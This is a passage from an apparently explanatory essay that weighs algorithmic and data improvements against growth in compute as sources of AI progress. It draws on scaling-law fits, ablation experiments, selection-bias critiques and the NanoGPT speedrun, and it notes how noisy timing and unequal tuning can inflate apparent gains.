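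Faster chips explain little of this. If chips improved at the pace of Moore's law, they account for a factor of 8 over those six years, and the remaining factor of about 37,500 came from spending more money and running more chips in parallel. On a logarithmic scale, faster chips account for 13% of the growth in effective compute, more spending and parallelism for 67%, and better methods for 20%.

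So if the progress after 2012 came from more computing power, that power came mostly from larger budgets rather than faster chips. Hernandez and Brown may have underestimated the chips' share, because they assumed the Moore's-law pace and didn't measure the chips that laboratories bought. Spending more on chips also isn't enough, because researchers have to find ways to make thousands of them work on one network at once, which Hernandez and Brown call a scientific question.

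### The least compute for a fixed result

The simpler way to measure progress in methods is to track the least compute needed to reach a fixed score. Hernandez and Brown did this for AlexNet's accuracy by training popular image networks from open-source code. For each network that set a new record for least compute, the table splits the savings into fewer passes through the data and less computation per pass. A figure below 1 means that the number of passes or the computation per pass increased.

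| Network | Year | Reduction in passes | Reduction in computation per pass | Total reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GoogLeNet | 2014 | 11 | 0.38 | 4.3 |
| MobileNet | 2017 | 8.2 | 1.35 | 11 |
| ShuffleNet | 2017 | 3.8 | 5.5 | 21 |
| ShuffleNet, second version | 2018 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 25 |
| EfficientNet | 2019 | 22 | 2.0 | 44 |

This method needs no theory of how scores depend on compute, but small choices can change the result a lot. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training data (78.8% against 79.1%). If training had stopped there, the total reduction in compute would be 30-fold instead of 44-fold. In the other direction, Hernandez and Brown changed how the step size shrinks during training, and this alone often made the newer networks look two to four times as efficient.

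The rate also varies between tasks. The compute needed to match a more accurate image network, ResNet-50, fell tenfold in four years, about the same pace as for AlexNet. For English-to-French translation, the compute needed fell 61-fold in three years. The compute for OpenAI's program that plays the video game Dota fell fivefold in two months, but that was one team improving its own system.

In 2013, Katja Grace compared the contributions of algorithms and hardware in older fields of computing. As Hernandez and Brown summarise her study, the fields included chess, Go, physics simulation, mixed integer programming (planning problems in which some quantities must be whole numbers) and SAT solving (finding values that make a logical formula true). Better algorithms typically contributed 50% to 100% as much as better hardware, or between a third and a half of the total gain. For chess and Go,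 Grace estimated how many rating points a doubling of hardware brings and credited the rest of the improvement to software. She warned that her figures were probably optimistic, because people tend to keep good records in fields that are advancing quickly.

The gain from better algorithms is unusually easy to isolate in mixed integer programming, because anyone can run old and new versions of the commercial software on the same computer. On a set of 1,892 problems, the software's speed doubled every 13 months for 21 years, making it several hundred thousand times faster. Hardware became about 1,500 times faster over the same period. However, the head of a company that sells such software designed the comparison, and he had an interest in showing a large gain.

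To compare the contributions of software and hardware to SAT solving, Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020) ran 2019 solvers on 1999 hardware and early-2000s solvers on 2019 hardware. *Algorithmic progress in language models* reports that the two combinations solved a similar number of problems, so software and hardware had contributed about equally over two decades. A similar test would settle the dispute about machine learning, but nobody can run it, because a 1999 computer would take far too long to train a modern language model.

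### Adding time to a scaling law

Tracking the least compute uses only the record holders, and there are few of them. The other method fits a formula to every model for which researchers know the score, the compute and the release date. In its simplest form, the formula is

S = k ln C + g t

S is the score, C is training compute and t is the release date in years. The constant k measures how much the score rises with compute, and g measures how much it rises each year at fixed compute. Comparing models from the same year that used different amounts of compute gives k, and comparing models from different years that used the same compute gives g. A year of better methods then raises the score as much as multiplying compute by e^(g/k).

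Suppose that ten times as much compute adds 5 points, and that scores at fixed compute rise by 3 points a year. A year of better methods is then equivalent to 10^(3/5), or about 4 times as much compute. If ten times as much compute added only 2.5 points, it would be equivalent to 10^(3/2.5), or about 16 times as much. Halving k, the estimated effect of compute, squares the estimated gain from methods, so a modest error in k can produce a large error in that gain.

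Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, applied this approach to ImageNet, using data on about a hundred networks. According to Epoch AI's summary, *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, they found that every nine months, better algorithms contributed as much as a doubling of compute. At that rate, the compute needed would fall by a factor of about 650 over the seven years that Hernandez and Brown studied, compared with the factor of 44 they measured on ImageNet. One possible reason for the difference is that Hernandez and Brown measured only how little compute a network needed to match AlexNet, a target that soon became easy, while the formula also draws on much more accurate networks.

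For language models, *Algorithmic progress in language models* uses a more detailed formula. It starts from a scaling law, which predicts a model's average error L at guessing the next word fragment from its number of weights N and its number of training fragments D. It then lets both become more effective every year:

L = A / (N e^(nt))^α + B / (D e^(dt))^β

The first term is the error from having too few weights, and the second is the error from too little text. The constants n and d are the yearly rates at which better methods increase the effective number of weights and the effective amount of text.

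For example, suppose that each weight becomes twice as effective every 24 months and each fragment of text every 12 months. After 24 months, the effective number of weights has doubled and the effective amount of text has quadrupled. Effective compute is proportional to their product, so it has grown eightfold, which is three doublings in 24 months, or one every 8 months.

The real estimate is close to that. Anson Ho of Epoch AI and his colleagues collected 231 usable models from 2012 to 2023, along with their errors on Wikipedia articles and on the Penn Treebank, an older collection of text. They tried about 90 versions of the formula and kept the one that best combined simplicity with accuracy on held-out models. In this version, the compute needed for a given error halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. The ten best versions together gave 7.8 months,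 with an interval of 1.5 to 17.6.

They also estimated the transformer's compute-equivalent gain over earlier designs at about 7, though the interval ran from 3 to 46. On a logarithmic scale, this is about a fifth of all the gains from methods over the period. "Methods" here includes both better algorithms and better training text, because their formula can't separate the two.

### Splitting 22,000 and a million

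If the trend held from 2014 to 2023, better methods were worth about a 22,000-fold increase in compute. Actual compute grew about a million-fold. The base-10 logarithms of these gains are 4.34 and 6, so methods receive 42% of the credit and compute 58%. A tenfold error in the growth of compute matters little, since growth of ten million-fold would change the shares only to 38% and 62%.

Uncertainty about the halving time matters more. At the slow end of the confidence interval, nine years of progress amounts to a factor of about 190, and 27% of the gain is credited to methods. At the fast end, the factor is about 17 million and the share is 55%.

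The 22,000-fold saving is extrapolated rather than observed. It assumes that someone could have scaled up the methods of 2014 to match a model of 2023, and that those methods would have had the same disadvantage at every size. No two models in the dataset differ by even 10,000-fold, partly because nobody in 2014 trained a language model with enormous amounts of compute.

### Why the shares depend on the order

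That last assumption fails for some important methods. Epoch AI's review of this research reports experiments by Gundlach and colleagues in which a modern transformer's compute-equivalent gain over an LSTM was 6.3 at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. The table shows each model's effective compute at both scales as a multiple of the smaller LSTM run.

| | 10¹⁵ FLOP | 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
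| LSTM | 1 | 30 |
| Transformer | 6.3 | 780 |

A laboratory that moves from the top left to the bottom right increases its effective compute 780-fold. If it changes the method first, the transformer contributes a factor of 6.3, or 28% of the total on a logarithmic scale, and the extra compute contributes the other 72%. If it adds the compute first, the compute contributes a factor of 30, or 51%, and the transformer a factor of 26, or 49%. Both calculations are correct. Once the laboratory has both, removing only the transformer would lose 49% of the gain and removing only the extra compute would lose 72%, which adds up to 121%.

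Erdil and Besiroglu handled this with the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a joint profit among partners. The rule averages each partner's contribution over every order in which the partners could have joined. Here it credits 38% to the transformer, the average of 28% and 49%, and 62% to compute.

In the extreme case, a method brings no benefit on the smaller budget. The 6.3 in the table then becomes 1, and the method's share is 0% if it comes first and 49% if it comes second. Its Shapley share, the average of the two, is about 24%. Shapley shares always add up to 100% and don't favour either order, but averaging is only a convention. Neither the method nor the compute would have produced that share of the gain by itself.

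For ImageNet, Erdil and Besiroglu's Shapley shares were 25% to 70% for algorithms, 30% to 55% for compute and 10% to 30% for data. They concluded that algorithms had mattered roughly as much as compute. *Algorithmic progress in language models* uses averaging to divide the fall in perplexity among four factors: more weights, more text, better use of weights and better use of text. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely fragments the model is choosing between. The table combines the four factors into two.

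| From | To | Better methods | More weights and text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network, 2012 | LSTM, 2016 | 41% | 59% |
| Recurrent network, 2012 | Transformer, 2018 | 33% | 67% |
| Recurrent network, 2012 | GPT-3 | 19% | 81% |
| LSTM, 2016 | GPT-3 | 11% | 89% |
| Transformer, 2018 | GPT-3 | 7% | 93% |

These shares are mostly well below 42% because they compare particular models and divide a different quantity. A small share doesn't mean that methods improved slowly, though the shares seem to support the sceptic, especially in the last row. Spending on compute rose sharply around 2018, which lowers the share credited to methods even if they improve as fast as before. Ho and his colleagues compared halving times before and after 2018 and found no slowdown, and if anything a slight speed-up.

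The shares may also understate the contribution of methods. The Shapley value can divide credit only among the effects in the fitted formula, which assumes that a year of better methods multiplies the effective number of weights and amount of training text by the same factor for small and large models. If the transformer made it worthwhile to spend far more on compute, some of the gain that the table credits to scale depended on the transformer.

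In an online discussion of *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, one of the researchers noted that techniques designed for large models often do worse than older techniques when compute is limited. Researchers therefore have little reason to find out how well a modern small model could perform. As a result, the study's dataset contains few such models, which makes compute and training data look more necessary than they are.

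### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

Newer studies use broader measures than the error in predicting the next fragment of text. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) uses the approach behind the Epoch Capabilities Index to put 179 models on one scale. It estimates the effect of compute by comparing models within families that Meta trained at several sizes with the same recipe, so the differences within a family should come from compute and not from methods. On average, scores rose by 0.168 units each time compute grew by a factor of e (about 2.7). At fixed compute, the leading models gained 0.297 units a year. A year of better methods therefore raised scores as much as multiplying compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

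The estimate was 4 using the LLaMA 2 family, 5 using the original LLaMA family and 20 using the LLaMA 3.1 family, with confidence intervals that together ran from 1 to 50. Ho and his colleagues didn't know why the LLaMA 3.1 estimate was so much higher. A regression on all the models, with compute and release date as inputs, also gave 20.

They also tracked the least training compute used by any model within narrow bands of ability. The yearly reduction ranged from 2-fold to 400-fold, with a median of about 10-fold. Estimates made this way can be badly wrong over short periods. OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the training compute. If that rate continued for a year, the compute required would fall by a factor of 5¹², or about 240 million.

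Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) also tracked the least compute and found a median reduction of 16-fold a year. His overall guess was 20-fold. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, by Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker, used a statistical model and estimated 3-fold. Ho reviewed all of these estimates for Epoch AI's newsletter and gave a best guess of 10-fold, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 50.

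The last column of the table splits the credit using logarithms, on the assumption that compute doubles every six months, or quadruples every year.

| Estimate | Yearly reduction in compute | Range | Share of methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 3 | 1.5 to 64 | 44% |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | 3 | 2 to 40 | 44% |
| Ho and colleagues, within families | 6 | 1 to 50 | 56% |
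| Ho and colleagues, regression | 20 | 7 to 40 | 68% |
| Scher, overall guess | 20 | 2 to 200 (80% interval) | 68% |
| Epoch AI's review | 10 | 2 to 50 (80% interval) | 62% |

The range in the first row comes from newer data than the original paper used. Ho's best guess credits methods with about three-fifths of the gain, which reverses the split from the 22,000-fold figure. But the ends of his interval correspond to shares of 33% and 74%, so it is too wide to show whether methods contributed more than half.

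In favour of fast progress, Ho argues that quite different approaches are all consistent with a several-fold saving in compute each year. This also fits individual cases, such as OpenAI's small model gpt-oss-20b, which used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but does far better on a broad test of knowledge, implying a saving of 2 to 5 times a year. But a rate of 10 times a year would mean a million-fold saving in the six years between GPT-2 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, whose designs are fairly similar. Ho doubts that algorithms alone could have achieved this. He suspects that better training data, and a few methods whose gains grow with compute, account for much of the gain.

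### Consultants with thirteen models

All of these estimates rely on test scores or prediction errors, but Merali (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, measured how quickly people finished their work. More than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did tasks typical of their professions, which took an average of about 26 minutes each. Merali assigned each person at random to work without AI or with one of 13 language models.

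Each year of progress in the models cut the time per task by about 8%. To separate the contributions of compute and algorithms, Merali estimated that a tenfold increase in training compute cut the time by about 6%. Compute grew about sixfold a year, so it accounted for 4.8 points of the 8.3-point total (both in logarithmic units). He credited the remaining 3.5 points to algorithms. The paper gives the split as 56% for compute and 44% for algorithms, but 4.8 and 3.5 points work out at 58% and 42%, the split Merali gives in his discussion.

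This is close to the 58% and 42% split for language models, but probably by luck. The effect of compute wasn't statistically significant (p ≈ 0.31), so the results are compatible with compute having contributed anything from none of the gain to all of it. Newer models tended to use more compute, and the estimate for compute didn't adjust for release date, so it may include some of the benefit of newer methods. The share credited to algorithms is whatever compute didn't explain, including any improvement in how people used the models.

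### Do richer laboratories have better methods?

Merali could assign models to people at random, but nobody assigns compute to laboratories that way. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, pointed out that the formula for language models treats every laboratory's methods as equally good in any given year, when in fact they differ. A laboratory that knows how good its methods are will consider this when deciding how much compute and data to use.

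In the earlier example, the true effect of ten times as much compute is 5 points, and a year of better methods adds 3 points, which is worth 4 times as much compute. Suppose that compute also grows fourfold a year, so the typical score rises by about 6 points a year. If laboratories with ten times as much compute also have methods that are 1 point better, their models score 6 points higher than others from the same year. The formula doesn't account for this difference in methods, so it credits all 6 points to compute. At that rate, the yearly fourfold growth in compute appears to add about 3.6 points, which leaves 2.4 for progress in methods. The estimated value of a year of better methods therefore falls from 4 times as much compute to 2.5 times.

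The bias can also run the other way. A laboratory with excellent methods may lead the field on a modest budget, while a weaker rival spends heavily to keep up. If laboratories with ten times as much compute have methods that are 1 point worse, compute appears to add only 4 points, and the estimate for methods rises from 4 to 8. But if better-funded laboratories have better methods, as people usually assume, the published estimates give methods too little credit.

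Whitfill tested how much this could matter by simulating data in which models' efficiency in using text grew by 45% a year. The formula gave an estimate of 16.5% when the correlation between a laboratory's methods and the size of its dataset was 0.5, and 93% when the correlation was −0.5. He cautioned that the exact numbers depend on how much laboratories are assumed to differ.

Whitfill's evidence suggests that the estimates are too high. Experiments that keep the method fixed and vary only the amount of text put the exponent β at about 0.37, so doubling the text cuts the part of the error that depends on it by 23%. The fit to published models put β at about 0.04, so doubling the text cuts that part by less than 3%. Because extra text appears to help so little, the formula attributes the improvement to the passage of time. Whitfill calculated that this could overstate the rate of progress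 about ninefold, but called it a first-pass argument, since the two values of β could differ for many other reasons. *Algorithmic progress in language models* attributes the gap to the size of the models in its dataset.

Applying a ninefold correction to the whole trend would reduce the 22,000-fold gain to about threefold and the share credited to methods to 7%. That is hard to reconcile with direct measurements. Hernandez and Brown found a 61-fold reduction in the computing needed for translation over three years, and their comparison doesn't depend on β. Translation is a different task, and much of that reduction came from the transformer, but a threefold gain over nine years still looks too small.

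Ho accepted the criticism. In his review, he called the assumption of equal methods "clearly false" and Whitfill's argument "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". He still thought a severalfold saving each year was likely, because other approaches and individual cases point the same way. But many of those approaches also use published models, so they could share the same bias.

Measuring the effect of compute within model families is a better defence against the bias, because the method is the same throughout a family. It also gives a rough idea of the bias's size. On the same collection of models, the regression that mixed laboratories together gave a yearly factor of 20, and the family method gave 6. The logarithm of the mixed estimate is about 1.7 times that of the family estimate. By this estimate, the error is in the direction Whitfill gives but much smaller than ninefold. The evidence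 is weak, because all three families came from Meta and one of them gave 20 by itself.

Better statistics can't fully solve the problem while laboratories choose their own methods and budgets. Whitfill recommended experiments in which researchers set the method and the compute independently of each other or, failing that, studies of cases where something outside a laboratory's control changed its compute but not its methods.

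## What do controlled experiments show about individual innovations?

Whitfill's remedy was for researchers to set the method and the compute themselves, which Gundlach and colleagues did with small language models. They ran ablations, removing improvements from a modern transformer and measuring how much more compute it then needed. They also trained transformers and LSTMs of many sizes to see whether the transformer's advantage changes as training runs grow. An LSTM has to store everything it may need later in a fixed-size memory, whereas a transformer can look back directly at any earlier fragment in the passage.

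Most of the inventions they tested save little compute. The transformer is the exception, because it saves more and more as runs get larger.

### Taking a transformer apart

The transformer in the ablations had 3.6 million weights. Gundlach and colleagues compared how much compute each version needed to reach a loss (average prediction error) of 5.3, the lowest loss that every version reached.

| Modern choice | Older choice | Gain |
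|---|---|---|
| Rescaling signals before each step within a layer | Rescaling them afterwards | 1.87 |
| AdamW, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight | Gradient descent with momentum | 1.67 |
| Marking each fragment's position by a rotation | Marking it with fixed waves | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU, a newer unit function | GeLU, a smoothed ReLU | 1.17 |
| A simpler rescaling formula | The standard formula | 1.09 |
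| A newer schedule for shrinking the step size | Older schedules | under 1.05 |

These gains overlap, so multiplying them overstates their combined effect. Gundlach and colleagues built a "retro" transformer, similar to the original of 2017, by reversing four of the changes at once. The product of the separate gains is 3.55, but the modern transformer was only 1.33 times as efficient as the retro one. For the whole path from an LSTM to a modern transformer, the product is 21.7 and the measured gain was 7.9.

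They suggest this happens because the parts of a design suit each other. A Model T engine would probably do worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T, so swapping one part at a time exaggerates how much each new part contributed. Anyone who multiplies the gains claimed in separate papers makes the same mistake.

The exact size of the overlap is uncertain because these totals come from curves fitted to many training runs. Comparing individual runs instead gives a gain of 2.7 over the retro transformer and 5.9 over the LSTM.

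Some important changes were too hard to test at this size, so Gundlach and colleagues took estimates from other research. They used factors of 2 for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each fragment of text, 3 for better training text, and 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into fragments. Multiplying these by the measured 7.9 gives about 76. The statistical estimate of 22,000 is about 290 times as large.

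### An advantage that grows with the run

To look for the missing factor, Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers with 1.6 to 29 million weights and LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million on the same collection of web pages. They tuned the step size separately for each design. For each one, the loss L of the best models at compute C closely followed the formula

L = 1.9 + A / C^α

The 1.9 is the part of the error that no model can remove, because text is never fully predictable. The exponent α sets how quickly the rest of the error shrinks as compute grows. It was 0.093 for the modern transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM.

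Because the exponents differ, the transformer's gain can't be a single number. If an LSTM uses compute C and the transformer matches it with C / f(C), then

A₁ / C^0.067 = A₂ / (C / f(C))^0.093

where A₁ and A₂ are the constants for the two designs. Solving this makes f(C) proportional to C^(1 − 0.067/0.093), or about C^0.28. Each tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute therefore nearly doubles the transformer's advantage. When the removable part of the loss was 3.4, the transformer was 7.9 times as efficient, and at 2.5 it was 29 times as efficient. Extended to the compute of leading models in 2017, the curves give a gain of about 77.

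The retro transformer had an exponent of 0.089, so close to the modern one that Gundlach and colleagues treat the changes since 2017 as equally useful at every size. The small difference would still raise the gain from those changes by about 10% for each tenfold increase in compute, or by a factor of 1.8 between 10¹⁶ and 10²² FLOP. The gain from the transformer itself grows far more over the same range.

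They found one other gain that grows with scale, which came from correcting a mistake. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI advised developers to spend most of any extra compute on making models larger. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, who trained a model called Chinchilla, found that the number of weights and the amount of text should grow in about equal proportion. For a budget of 10²² FLOP, the older advice implies about 41 billion weights and 40 billion fragments of text, while the newer advice implies about 5 billion weights and 320 billion fragments.

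The formula in Gundlach and colleagues' appendix gives the two recipes equal efficiency at 10¹⁹ FLOP, but makes the newer one 1.2 times as efficient at 10²⁰ and 3.7 times as efficient at 1.3 × 10²². Small experiments would therefore barely have revealed the mistake in the older recipe, which wasted much more compute in large ones. The calculation assumes that developers followed the older advice until 2022, but for many models nobody outside the developer knows whether they did.

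### Adding up to 2023

Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a leading model of 2023, and combined the gains.

| Change | Gain | Share of the total, by logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Rebalancing model size and text | 3.7 | 16% |
| Everything else | 2.6 | 12% |
| All together | about 3,360 | 100% |

The last factor includes a factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts models, which the group took from other work. The other changes since 2017 that the group tested itself contribute a factor of only about 1.3. By this account, almost all the progress in methods over the period came from one invention and one correction.

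The total is still 6.5 times smaller than 22,000. Gundlach and colleagues left out a factor of 3 for better text and a factor of 1.68 for better splitting because they considered them too uncertain. Including both would multiply the total by about 5. But the 22,000 comes from errors on fixed collections of text, where better training text helps less than it does on tests of knowledge or reasoning.

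*Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026), from Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, estimates how much less methods would have improved if training runs had stopped growing. Based on figures from an earlier version of the experiments, methods became 21,400 times more efficient from 2017 to 2025 as compute grew, but would have become only 155 times more efficient for runs fixed at 10¹⁸ FLOP. Efficiency would have doubled about every 13 months instead of every 7, and nearly all of the 155-fold gain would still have come from the transformer.

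For small enough training runs, hardware has improved more than methods have. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that methods improved only about 20-fold at 10¹⁶ FLOP, while Moore's law gives a factor of 32 in ten years.

### Progress relative to what?

Suppose a laboratory adopts a mixture-of-experts transformer and then keeps its methods fixed while increasing its compute each year at the usual pace. Its compute-equivalent gain over an LSTM grows by about 63% a year, because the LSTM falls further behind at every new size. After five years, that gain is 11 times what it was. The gain over an ordinary transformer stays at 2, so by that measure the laboratory has made no further progress.

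Both measurements are correct. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that a rate of progress in methods means little without a stated baseline model. Fast progress relative to an old model does not guarantee progress relative to current ones.

Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, argues that the widely quoted halving of compute every eight months is largely an artefact of this kind. He thinks the gains from one change, the field's switch to the transformer in 2017 and 2018, have kept growing. Apart from the transformer, he thinks improvements to the learning algorithm itself have saved less than a factor of 10 in compute since 2018, or about 30% a year. Byrnes, who studies AI safety, notes that he has never trained a language model. One reader objected that the statistical studies include models of different dates and sizes, which should make it possible to separate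 the effect of new methods from that of growing compute, but conceded that date and compute rise together so closely that the results are very noisy.

Byrnes sees some support here for the view that researchers quickly get close to the best result their hardware and data allow, though he makes an exception for rare changes as large as the transformer. He quotes a 2018 guess by Paul Christiano, another AI-safety researcher, that 20 good graduate students from 1990, given the computers, software tools and data of 2017, could plausibly come close to the best results of 2017 within three years. Such a result would prove the sceptic right, but it remains a guess.

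Larger computers may also make such changes easier to find. Forethought imagines a world in which nobody had discovered the transformer by 2026. Even a badly built one might then beat an LSTM by a hundredfold, so researchers could hardly miss it. At 10¹⁵ FLOP, where the advantage is less than tenfold, poor tuning could hide most of it. Gundlach and colleagues add that some methods may do harm in small runs and help only in large ones, so researchers without a large computer would have no reason to keep them. This weakens the contrast between ideas and hardware, because better hardware also gave researchers the chance to recognise good ideas.

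### How far the curves can stretch

The largest LSTM runs used about 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the estimate for 2023 extends the curves by a factor of about 100,000. Epoch AI, whose researcher Anson Ho had led the 22,000-fold study, accepted that gains depend on scale but described this step as "heroically extrapolating". Gains might depend on scale differently in larger runs.

To test how much the slopes matter, Gundlach and colleagues changed the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction while holding the loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP to its measured value. The total gain then ranged from 485 to 35,860. The two scale-dependent changes accounted for most of the gain in every case, but the total remains about as uncertain as in the statistical studies. A revision of their analysis had already halved it, though the abstract listed for ICML, which accepted the work in 2026, still gives 6,930.

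Random error in the fitted curves is much too small to explain a 25% change. Poor tuning of the LSTM is a more likely source. Researchers spent years learning how to scale transformers, but Gundlach and colleagues found very little published work on scaling LSTMs. They started from a strong 2017 recipe and improved it by removing dropout, which reduced the loss of one small LSTM from 6.5 to 5.9. They settled on one layer after a two-layer version did worse at every size. Their LSTM also trained with backpropagation over only 32 fragments at a time, while the transformer could use 128.

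Better settings that helped LSTMs equally at every size would reduce the transformer's lead by a constant factor but would not change the slopes. To overturn the main result, the settings would have to help large LSTMs more than small ones. That can't be ruled out, but other evidence makes it less likely. Droppo and Elibol had found a steeper slope for transformers than for LSTMs in speech models, and Sanderson and colleagues estimated a 20- to 50-fold gain for the transformer at around 10¹⁹ FLOP. However, several studies of other pairs of designs found little difference in slope.

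The experiments also left out many methods. A reader of Byrnes's essay wrote that the field has produced more than 40 innovations, while the ablations tested about six, and listed some 15 untested ones from recent Chinese models. One of Gundlach's group replied that many of these came after mid-2023, where their study ends. A more serious problem is that the factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts models may be too low. Forethought cites estimates from two studies, one of 7 at 10²² FLOP and the other of 20 at 10²⁰ FLOP, and in both studies the gain keeps growing with compute. If either is right, the transformer isn't the only invention whose value has grown with the size of the training run.

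Scale can't explain all of the progress either. Epoch AI notes that models improved over the past year with little growth in training compute, and suspects better data was the reason.

### Better text or better models?

Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han tested the role of data in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, published by the Dwarkesh Podcast in September 2026. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they picked one openly published model recipe and one public collection of training text, then trained models with these recipes on the different collections. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo-2. The oldest collection was OpenWebText, which contains pages that Reddit users had recommended, and the newest was UltraFineWeb, which is far larger and was filtered by a trained classifier to remove less useful pages.

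A model's loss depends on the text used to measure it, so Patel and Han scored the models on ten fairly easy sets of questions instead. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, switching from 2019 to 2025 training text improved scores as much as using 12.0 times the compute, and changing the recipe improved them as much as using 3.7 times the compute. On a logarithmic scale, two-thirds of the gain came from data.

They describe the two gains as mostly independent, because a fixed effect for each recipe plus one for each collection explains 88% of the variation in scores. But their compute figures suggest more overlap. If the gains were independent, changing both should be equivalent to using about 44 times as much compute (12.0 × 3.7). They measured a combined gain of 1.57 times a year, or only about 15 times over six years, so multiplying the separate gains again overstates the total.

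Patel and Han warn against concluding that work on models mattered less. Much of that work made it possible to train large models, by keeping gradients stable and fitting the calculation into memory, and a small experiment doesn't measure that benefit. Careful data selection may also matter less for large models. A small network has limited capacity and benefits from carefully chosen text, while a large one can learn from almost any text and would have to repeat a heavily filtered collection many times. Forethought cites a study in which filtering helped less as compute grew, until using all the text worked best.

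The choice of recipes, text and questions also affects the result. The Pile, which mixes web pages with scientific papers, legal opinions and computer code, did worse than the older OpenWebText, probably because the questions were in ordinary English. The Pile might have done better than OpenWebText on questions about programming. Patel and Han tuned little except the step size, and for OLMo-2 they could use settings its developers had already found for small models. They did not test text written by experts or by other models, on which laboratories now spend heavily.

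The falling cost of training GPT-2 gives a rough check. OpenAI spent about $43,000 to train it in 2019. Seven years later, Karpathy could beat its score on a broad set of tests for about $73, a 600-fold reduction (quoted in Willison, 2026). Byrnes suggests that this might combine a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 8 from better data, 5 from better learning algorithms and 2.5 from code that makes fuller use of the chips. He guessed these factors so that they would multiply to 600, so they show only that his account is possible. By his estimates, hardware contributes 28% of the gain on a logarithmic scale, data 33%, and algorithms and code together 39%.

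### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest with fixed hardware and data. Volunteers race to train a language model with 124 million weights, the size of the smallest GPT-2, on eight H100 graphics processors. The model must reach a loss of 3.28 on a fixed collection of web text, and contestants may change almost anything else. The first entry, in May 2024, took 45 minutes. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* (2026), 82 recorded steps have since cut this to less than two minutes, a 33-fold speedup.

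The times are reliable. For *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025), researchers reran 19 of the records on their own machines and got almost exactly the same results. Because the chips and data were fixed, the whole gain came from better methods, which can't be said of the gains in the statistical estimates.

But the contest measures minutes, and a program can save minutes without saving computation. BlinkDL's *Modded-NanoGPT-RWKV*, which keeps a copy of the contest's early documentation, shows that the record fell from 13.1 to 12.0 minutes when the contestants installed a newer version of PyTorch, the software library they were using. Arithmetic with fewer digits and better division of work among the eight processors also saved time. Early on, though, much of the saving was in computation too. By November 2024 the record was 7.8 minutes, and training used 1.7 billion fragments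 of text instead of 10 billion, so the time and the amount of text had both fallen almost sixfold.

The starting point also makes progress look faster than it was. The 45-minute entry closely copied a design from 2019, so contestants could begin by adding ideas that others had published since. METR (2026) sorted the first 77 records, which together made training 31 times as fast, by where each idea came from.

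| Origin of the idea | Combined speedup | Share, by logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| Taken directly from a paper or software library | 6.7 | 55% |
| Adapted from earlier work | 3.0 | 32% |
| Invented for the contest | 1.6 | 14% |

One person did the sorting with the help of an AI model, so the divisions are rough. Only one of the first 20 records relied on a new invention, compared with a third of the later ones. Progress slowed as borrowed ideas ran out. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* describes a record that reached three minutes by January 2025, stayed near there until July, and then fell to 2 minutes 20 seconds. METR cites two analyses that go back to the original 2019 GPT-2 and put the saving in computation at only 1.6 to 1.7 times a year.

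The contest is also limited because it has only one target, set for a small model. In October 2024 its organisers used their methods to train a model with 1.5 billion weights for $233, and it matched the largest GPT-2 on a reading test. Karpathy's version cost $576, about 2.5 times as much. At the time, the contest's small model trained about three and a half times as fast as at the start. Most, but not all, of the gain therefore carried over to a model twelve times as large, though today's leading models are far larger still.

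Chance variation in run time is also easy to mistake for a small improvement. METR (2026) later set AI agents to work on the contest, starting from record 78. Two older models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, appeared to make progress, but METR found no gain when it timed their final programs again. The agents had tried many versions and kept those that happened to run fast. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real gains of about 1% and 1.5%, respectively. METR estimates, with great uncertainty, that a human contestant needs about 16 hours to make a 1% gain, most of it spent on ideas that fail.

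### Published gains under equal tuning

People who publish a new method can make the same mistake. Suppose two methods are equally good, and changing the settings moves their scores up or down by about 1 point. If researchers try 20 settings for the new method and only one for the old, the new method will win by nearly 2 points on average. To see how much of a published gain is real, someone has to tune both methods equally hard.

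In the 2017 paper *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, Gábor Melis, Chris Dyer and Phil Blunsom used an automatic search to tune an ordinary LSTM, a twenty-year-old design, alongside newer recurrent networks that had been reported to perform better. With proper tuning and protection against overfitting, the LSTM beat the newer networks. Gundlach and colleagues took most of their LSTM settings from this study, so they compared the transformer with a stronger LSTM than many papers of the time had used.

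*A Metric Learning Reality Check* (2020), by Kevin Musgrave, Serge Belongie and Ser-Nam Lim, found something similar in image recognition, for methods that teach a network to place similar pictures close together. Papers from the previous four years had often claimed to more than double the accuracy of methods from a decade before. Some had used a stronger underlying network for the new method than for the old one, or had used the test images to choose settings. Under equal conditions, the improvement over the years was "marginal at best".

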